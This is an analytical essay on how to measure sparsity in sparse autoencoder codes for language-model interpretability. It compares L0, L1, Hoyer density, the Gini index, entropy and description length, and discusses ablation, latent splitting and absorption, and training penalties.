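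Their shares don't settle this either. The small latents in B hold 26% of the amplitude but only 1.7% of the energy. If all 64 directions are orthogonal, removing the small latents removes 1.7% of the reconstruction's energy, ignoring the decoder's constant. But if the 56 small latents all point in one direction, orthogonal to the others, their combined contribution has length 2.8 and accounts for 49% of the reconstruction's energy.

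Ablation can test whether B's 56 small latents matter. It sets them all to zero, feeds the resulting reconstruction back into the language model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token than with the full code. If the predictions barely change over many tokens with codes like B, a reader can skip the small latents, and B is the sparser code for practical purposes. If the predictions get much worse, L0 gives a better idea of how much there is to explain.

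If the small activations don't matter at all, there are 8 latents to inspect, but none of the counts in the table gives 8, and even (L1/L2)² gives 14.3. Counting activations above some threshold would be more direct, and ablation could supply the threshold that the older work on L0 lacked. The threshold would have to be checked again for each model and layer.

The small latents have to be removed together, because removing them one at a time can be misleading when their contributions cancel. In the two-latent example, removing one latent causes 25 times as much squared error as removing both. Delisle and Tan saw a related effect in GPT-2. When they removed each of the 50 most important latents separately, the increases in prediction loss added up to 4.83. When they removed 455 latents that leaned towards PC1 together, the loss rose by only 2.39. The two sets of latents aren't identical, so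 this isn't a clean test of joint removal. In Qwen, removing the top 50 together raised the loss by 5.65, close to the 5.50 total from removing them separately.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero may be unusual for a latent in a given context, so researchers sometimes substitute a value that the latent takes elsewhere. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that this choice strongly affected which latents ranked as important. Only 4% of the top 50 had a close match in another training run when they replaced activations at every token, compared with 83% when they replaced only nonzero activations with other nonzero ones. An ablation test of small activations is therefore more convincing if its results are similar under more than one replacement rule.

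Even a clear result would measure only the effect on the model, not the reader's effort to interpret the activations. In the Golden Gate Bridge example, weak activations covered a wider range of subjects than strong ones. If small activations affect the predictions, they may take more work to explain than large ones, and a measure that gives them less weight would understate that work.

### Latents that split

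One autoencoder may represent a concept with a single latent, while another spreads it over two. The effect on the sparsity score depends on whether the two latents fire together or on different inputs.

Suppose one latent fires at 1 on each of four tokens. Two latents with the same decoder direction could replace it, either by both firing at 0.5 on all four tokens or by each firing at 1 on a separate pair of tokens. The reconstruction is the same in all three cases.

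| Arrangement | L0 per token | L1 over four tokens | Sum of the latents' L2 norms across tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| one latent | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| two that fire together | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| two that fire on different tokens | 1 | 4 | 2.83 |

When one latent is split into two that fire together with equal magnitude, their contribution to L0 doubles from one to two. If no other latents are active, every effective count also doubles. The split is a Robin Hood transfer because it moves half of one latent's magnitude to a silent latent, which is half the gap between them. The lower sparsity score is appropriate, since the code now uses two latents where one would do.

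Yaish and colleagues study the same change as the false-names problem. They prove that a measure is immune to it exactly when it depends only on total wealth. For a code, such measures are functions of L1, which is why L1 is 4 in every row. Because they don't respond to this change, they would not detect wasted latents.

Relative measures also may not reflect redundant latents. If every latent splits into two that fire together and the dictionary doubles in size, the new code is a clone of the old one with every entry halved. Its score is unchanged under any measure that satisfies Cloning and Scaling.

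When the two latents fire on different tokens, each code keeps the same nonzero values but in different positions. L0 and every effective count stay the same, so no count computed one token at a time can detect the split. A relative measure rises in a larger dictionary because of the extra zeros. The Matryoshka paper gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas.

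This kind of split makes the dictionary more work to catalogue, but it doesn't make a single token harder to explain, and the narrower latents may even be easier to understand. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more troublesome case in GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents together represent a two-valued property of a word's position. These latents fire on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious theme. Each code may look sparse, but examining a single latent reveals only part of the property.

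Detecting the split requires comparing tokens. The last column of the table does this by taking the L2 norm of each latent's activations over the four tokens and adding the norms. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea as a training penalty, computing the norms over a batch of inputs. It applies the penalty mainly to pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, since otherwise the penalty would push unrelated concepts into one latent. The penalty doesn't detect latents that split but always fire together in fixed proportions, so it complements L0 instead of replacing it.

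Jin and colleagues also analyse absorption, in which a specific latent encodes part of what a general latent would otherwise encode. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" already encodes the initial letter. Suppose the general and specific parts are orthogonal and both have length 1. Separate latents give the code (1, 1), while a combined latent gives (0, 1.41). Absorption therefore reduces L0 from 2 to 1, L1 from 2 to 1.41, and every effective count to 1.

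All of these measures therefore score the absorbed code as sparser, although the general latent now has an exception that its description may not mention. Requiring the six properties doesn't prevent this, because any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling must score (0, 1.41) as sparser than (1, 1). According to the survey, an absorbed dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. We can't tell from sparsity alone which description is more useful.

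### Codes with no active latents

An encoder can set every latent to zero, and the decoder then returns only its constant. L0 for this code is 0, but the Gini index, Hoyer's measure, (L1/L2)² and the entropies based on shares are undefined because they all divide by zero.

Software that averages a score over many tokens needs a rule for empty codes. For an effective count, 0 is the natural choice because it agrees with L0 and there are no latents to inspect. The count then jumps from 0 to 1 when a single latent activates, however weakly. Leaving empty codes out raises the average. If a tenth of the codes are empty and the rest have an effective count of 50, the average is 45 with the empty codes and 50 without them. Any average that omits empty codes should therefore be accompanied by the fraction of codes that are empty.

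## Measures other than L0 in sparse autoencoder research

Several studies of sparse autoencoders use Hoyer's measure, the Gini index or entropy. L0 is usually computed on a single token's code, but the studies described here apply these measures to other vectors. Their results therefore measure different things, even where the formula is the same.

### Three vectors to score

Running an autoencoder on many tokens produces a table of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each latent. Each row is a code, and each column contains one latent's activations on all the tokens. The usage vector lists each latent's firing rate, which is the fraction of tokens on which it fires.

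Sparsity in one of these vectors doesn't imply sparsity in the others. Suppose there are four tokens and four latents, and every activation is 0 or 1.

| Pattern | Codes | Histories | Usage vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| one latent fires on all four tokens | one-hot | one flat, three empty | one-hot |
| a different latent fires on each token | one-hot | one-hot | flat |
| all four latents fire on the same token | one flat, three empty | one-hot | flat |

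Mean L0 is 1 in all three cases. Most people would want the second pattern, in which codes and histories are sparse and activity is spread across the latents.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) both apply sparsity measures to histories. Chaudhry and colleagues apply them to the usage vector. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) apply them to a language model's own hidden states, which are not codes.

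| Study | Vector | Measure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* | history | Hoyer density | penalty and score |
| Dooms and colleagues | history minus a learned offset | Hoyer density | penalty |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | usage vector | Gini index, entropy | score |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | average activation of each latent | (L1/L2)² | check during training |
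| Jin and colleagues | last hidden state | Hoyer's measure, top-k energy | score |

### Hoyer density in bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder computes two weighted sums of the activation vector's entries for each latent and multiplies them, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes only one. The product can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so L0 would count nearly every latent as active on nearly every token. In the 2025 study, 99% of one latent's 128,000 sampled activations were smaller than 0.00002, but L0 would still have counted them.

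Both studies therefore train with a graded penalty. To the reconstruction error they add α times the Hoyer density of each latent's history:

density = (L1/L2 − 1) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the batch. This is 1 minus Hoyer's measure, so a low density means a sparse history.

The formula printed in the 2025 paper has the number of latents in place of n, but the paper's text and code both compute the density over tokens. The paper also claims that a vector of length n with k nonzero entries has a density of at most k/n. When the k entries are equal, the formula gives (√k − 1)/(√n − 1), which can be much higher. For 64 equal entries out of 16,384, the density is 0.055, while the claimed maximum is 0.004.

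*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* tested the penalty on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 16,384 latents. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error, but stronger penalties increased the error. At α = 1, about 2% of the latents still had dense histories.

These densities are easier to judge as effective counts, (L1/L2)², which for a long history are close to the squared density times n. A latent with a density of 0.6 is as concentrated as one that fires with equal strength on 36% of tokens, and a density of 0.2 corresponds to 4%. By comparison, the average latent in a TopK autoencoder with 64 of 16,384 latents active fires on 0.4% of tokens.

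Multiplying two weighted sums would produce a density of about 0.6, the starting value here, even if the latents had learned nothing. Over many samples, the product of two independent Gaussian numbers has a density of 2/π, or 0.64, and the square of one Gaussian number has a density of 0.58. The drop to 0.2 is more interesting because it did not make reconstruction worse.

Scoring histories rather than codes avoids the need to standardise the decoder first, because rescaling a single latent changes the shares within each code but not the density of that latent's history. However, the density of a history does not directly limit how many latents fire together. In the third pattern above, every history has a density of 0, although all four latents fire on one token.

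### A learned offset

In the 2026 version, the autoencoder learns an offset for each latent and subtracts it from the history before computing the density. Dooms and colleagues want to reward latents whose activations cluster around any value, not only zero. With an offset of 4, for example, the history (1, 4, 4, 4) becomes (−3, 0, 0, 0), which has a density of 0.

If the offset is always the best one, adding a constant to the whole history doesn't change the density. The measure therefore fails Rising Tide, and since it satisfies Scaling, it must fail Robin Hood too. For example, moving 1 from the 5 to the 0 in (0, 4, 4, 5) gives (1, 4, 4, 4), which is a proper Robin Hood transfer. But it lowers the best density from 0.21 to 0, so the history counts as sparser.

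That may suit a latent with no natural zero. But the latent in the example is still active when its value is 4, because it adds four times its pattern to the reconstruction. Someone interpreting the latent has to treat this contribution as part of a constant background.

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a default penalty strength of α = 0.3. They varied α and compared the resulting autoencoders using only their weights. Autoencoders with similar sparsity matched by more than 90% in the overall subspace they captured, but their individual latents matched by only 15% to 50%. The penalty strength thus affects which latents a researcher interprets, even when the autoencoders do nearly the same thing overall.

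They also present a theorem that quadratic latents are intrinsically much sparser than linear ones. Their example is a random input of length 1 with 1,024 entries, for which a squared projection is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as likely as a plain projection to exceed 0.5. Most of this difference comes from the threshold, because a squared projection exceeds 0.5 only when the projection itself exceeds 0.71 in magnitude. If both latents had the same threshold on the projection itself, the quadratic one would fire twice as often, because it also responds to inputs in the opposite direction.

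### How evenly a dictionary works

Chaudhry and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, another small language model. They compared TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net, which penalizes a weighted L1 norm and the sum of squares. Explained variance is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. At a mean L0 of about 128, the averages over several training runs were as follows:

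| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of firing rates | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| normalised entropy of firing rates | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| share of firing from the busiest 10% of latents | 86% | 48% |
| dead latents | 12% | 3% |
| explained variance | 0.904 | 0.854 |

Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its maximum, ln N. The two figures correspond to about 530 and 1,770 equally active latents, although the figures themselves look fairly close. The Gini index gives lower counts, about 400 and 1,350, in nearly the same ratio.

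Dead latents account for little of the difference between TopK and the elastic net. Excluding them, using the identity that separates zeros from nonzero entries, gives a Gini index of roughly 0.89 for TopK and 0.66 for the elastic net, so TopK's live latents were used much less evenly.

All of these statistics depend on how often a latent fires, not how strongly. The paper describes the 86% as a share of "activation mass", but its definition uses firing rates. A latent that fires weakly on every token therefore counts as the most active.

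The comparison also disadvantages TopK, which was trained without the auxiliary loss that usually keeps latents alive. The loss was omitted to isolate the effect of the designs and to keep the amount of compute comparable. The ranking by dead latents also depends on the sparsity level. At a mean L0 of about 16, 2.3% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with 6.6% of the elastic net's.

Chaudhry and colleagues treat a lower Gini index as better, but the ideal value is probably not 0. As they point out, word frequencies in natural language are highly skewed, and a specific concept may appear only once in several million tokens. If the firing rates of 4,096 latents followed Zipf's law, with each rate inversely proportional to the latent's rank but capped at one firing per token, their Gini index would be about 0.68 at a mean L0 of 128. The elastic net is close to this benchmark and TopK is well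 above it, though a steeper distribution would raise the benchmark towards TopK's value. An autoencoder with a Gini index far below the benchmark might be splitting common concepts into many latents.

### Hidden states are not codes

Jin and colleagues study how a language model's hidden state changes when a question gets harder. They use the final-layer vector for the last prompt token. Their main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the vector's energy in its largest 5% or 10% of entries. They also use Hoyer's measure and an effective rank, which falls as magnitude becomes more concentrated.

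Harder questions gave sparser vectors. On 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between level and sparsity was above 0.89 in magnitude for every measure. The vectors also became sparser when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when the context was longer, and when the context contradicted what the model had learned. With contradictory context, top-5% energy rose by about 0.06 and Hoyer's measure by about 0.04.

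The trend is clear in averages over a dataset but noisy for single questions. The reported p-values on 10,000 problems from a second mathematics collection are below 10⁻¹¹⁷. With that many problems, a correlation of only about 0.23 would produce such a p-value, so it is little evidence of how well sparsity predicts the difficulty of any one problem.

Agreement between the measures is useful here because top-k energy, taken alone, does not satisfy the Robin Hood axiom. In (0, 1, 3, 5), the top 25% of entries is the 5, which holds 71% of the energy. Under the axiom, moving 0.5 from the 3 to the 1 should lower the score, but it raises the 5's share to 75%.

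The paper interprets the result as the model relying on a more concentrated set of features. This doesn't follow for the features a sparse autoencoder learns, because each decoder direction usually spreads over many entries of the hidden state. For example, (4, 4, 4, 4) is as dense as a vector can be, but it has only one nonzero coefficient in a basis that includes (1, 1, 1, 1). A hidden state can therefore become sparser while its code becomes denser, and testing for this would require measuring the sparsity of both.

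### Why L1 shrinks activations

L1 is the standard example of a measure that works better as a training penalty, which has to guide an optimiser, than as a score, which has to rank finished codes. It also has a drawback as a penalty.

Suppose one latent, with a decoder direction of length 1, has to reconstruct an input of size a along that direction. With an L1 penalty, training minimises

½(a − z)² + λz

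The minimum is at z = a − λ, or at 0 if a is smaller than λ. The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also makes every remaining activation too small by λ. Chaudhry and colleagues found that plain L1 needed a large λ to suppress overlapping latents on Pythia 70M. At a mean L0 of about 22, the loss of magnitude reached about 25%.

For any other smooth penalty, the shortfall is λ times the penalty's slope at z. The table lists it for λ = 0.25.

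| Penalty on z | Slope | Shortfall at z = 1 | Shortfall at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (L1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| √z (Lp with p = 1/2, without the outer power) | 1/(2√z) | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| tanh z | 1 − tanh² z | 0.105 | 0.0003 |
| 1 if z > 0 (L0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lp (with p < 1) and tanh penalties shrink large activations less than small ones because their curves flatten out, but they are harder to optimise. For example, the slope of √z (p = 1/2) becomes infinite at 0, so gradient descent cannot move a latent away from 0 in small steps, even when using that latent would lower the total loss. L0 causes no shrinkage, but its slope is zero for every nonzero activation, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

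### Ways around shrinkage

Later designs separate whether a latent fires from how large its activation is. Gated autoencoders compute the two in separate parts of the encoder, and JumpReLU combines learned thresholds with an L0 penalty. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k is fixed in advance, so its main loss is just the reconstruction error. But a latent that is never in the top k receives no training signal from that loss, so TopK usually needs an auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents.

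The adaptive elastic net keeps L1 but gives each latent its own weight:

weight = (reference activation / average activation of the latent)^γ

The reference is the mean over the most active latents, and the weights are limited to between 0.01 and 10. With γ = 0.5, a latent at a hundredth of the reference gets a weight of 10, while one at four times the reference gets 0.5, so more active latents should shrink less. Some shrinkage remained in practice. At a mean L0 of 128, the reconstructions had 88% of the original activations' L1 norm, compared with 95% for TopK.

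Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even usage to this weighting, which they say penalises highly active latents more, but their formula penalises them less. The sum-of-squares penalty is a more plausible cause, because it is lower when latents share the activation. For example, if two latents have the same direction and their activations must sum to 1, the sum of squares is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), while L1 is 1 for both.

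The negative sum of squares would be a bad sparsity score because it rises under every Robin Hood transfer, when it should fall. It can still help as a small part of a training objective by making the best code change smoothly with the input. Without the adaptive weights, however, it produced codes with more than 200 active latents.

Hoyer density is scale-invariant, so shrinking all of a latent's activations by the same factor doesn't lower it. Both studies of bilinear autoencoders use it as a penalty for this reason. But scale invariance also lets an optimiser lower the density by enlarging the strongest activations instead of removing weak ones, and only the reconstruction error prevents this.

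A measure used as the training penalty is also a weak test of the resulting autoencoder. The fall in density from 0.6 to 0.2 mainly confirms that the optimisation worked, and the more informative result is that reconstruction error stayed flat. TopK is an extreme case because it fixes L0 at k on every token.

### Description length as a rival

Another approach is to ask how many bits someone would need to transmit a code. The sender first has to name the active latents. There are N-choose-k possible sets of k latents out of N, so naming one takes

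log₂(N choose k) bits

For k = 64 and N = 16,384, naming the latents one by one would take 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Their order doesn't matter, which saves 296 bits and leaves 600.

| k | N | Bits to name the active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16,384 | 330 |
| 64 | 16,384 | 600 |
| 64 | 65,536 | 728 |
| 128 | 65,536 | 1,332 |

Each doubling of the dictionary size N adds about k bits to the description length, where k is the number of active latents. Adding zeros therefore makes a code less sparse by this measure, while the Babies axiom requires it to make the code more sparse. The number of active latents affects description length far more than the dictionary size does, so a code with 64 active latents out of 16,384 ranks well ahead of one with 128 out of 65,536, unlike under the Gini index or Hoyer's measure.

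A larger dictionary does not lengthen the description if the extra latents are dead and the receiver knows it. A sender who knows the firing rates can give common latents short codewords and dead latents none. Suppose latents fire independently, with 64 active on average. If all 16,384 fire equally often, the average description length is about 604 bits. If half are dead and the others fire twice as often, it falls to 540 bits. Uneven usage therefore shortens the description, although Chaudhry and colleagues count it as a fault.

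Besides the names of the active latents, the message must include their activations and the remaining reconstruction error. Sending 64 activations at 8 bits each adds 512 bits. If the error were left out, an empty code would always give the shortest message. Measuring the error in bits removes the need to choose λ, but researchers still have to choose the precision of the activations and the error.

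The receiver also needs the dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 directions, each with 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits, takes about 1.07 billion bits to send. That is 107 bits per token for a dataset of 10 million tokens, and about 1 bit per token for a billion. The size of the dataset therefore affects how large a dictionary is worth using.

Description length also has limits as a measure of interpretability. The number of bits needed to name the active latents depends only on which ones are active, so it fails Robin Hood, as L0 does. Dooms and colleagues, who cite *Interpretability as compression* by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, consider description length the natural way to measure a dictionary's complexity. They argue that it requires a well-defined length for the model itself, independent of any data, and that few nonlinear models have one. They think bilinear latents do, because each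 is a polynomial and its coefficients fully describe it. But a short list of coefficients isn't necessarily easy for a person to understand.

### Reconstruction, importance and interpretability

A sparsity score is most useful if it predicts something people care about. The results from these autoencoders show that a code can easily do well on one such target and poorly on another.

Reconstruction is a poor guide to the right level of sparsity, because it can keep improving after the number of active latents passes the true number of active features. In the synthetic test by Chaudhry and colleagues, which had 16 active features per sample, the TopK and elastic net designs both reconstructed better with about 32 active latents than with 16. Explained variance rose from 0.470 to 0.547 for TopK and from 0.507 to 0.665 for the elastic net.

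More even use of the latents also came with worse reconstruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and a mean L0 of about 128, the elastic net cut the proportion of dead latents from 80% to 39% but lowered explained variance from 0.656 to 0.469. The paper leaves human evaluation to future work, so it is still unclear whether the elastic net's latents are easier to understand.

In the bilinear autoencoders, the latents most important for reconstruction were not always the most interesting to a reader. One variant in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* learns to put the latents that matter most for reconstruction first, and the dense latents moved to the front. In the later study, Dooms and colleagues left two of the first few latents out of their examples because they were "dense and uninteresting", and they estimate that about 10% of all latents are dense. Looking for latents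 that have activated sparsely may therefore help to find ones worth reading, but deleting the dense ones on that basis would be a mistake.

A direct test of a measure would need autoencoders with the same L0 and similar reconstruction error but different values of the measure. People could then use each latent's description to predict when it fires, and the measure would be worth reporting alongside L0 if their success varied with it. Without matching on L0, a correlation might arise only because codes with fewer active latents are easier to read.
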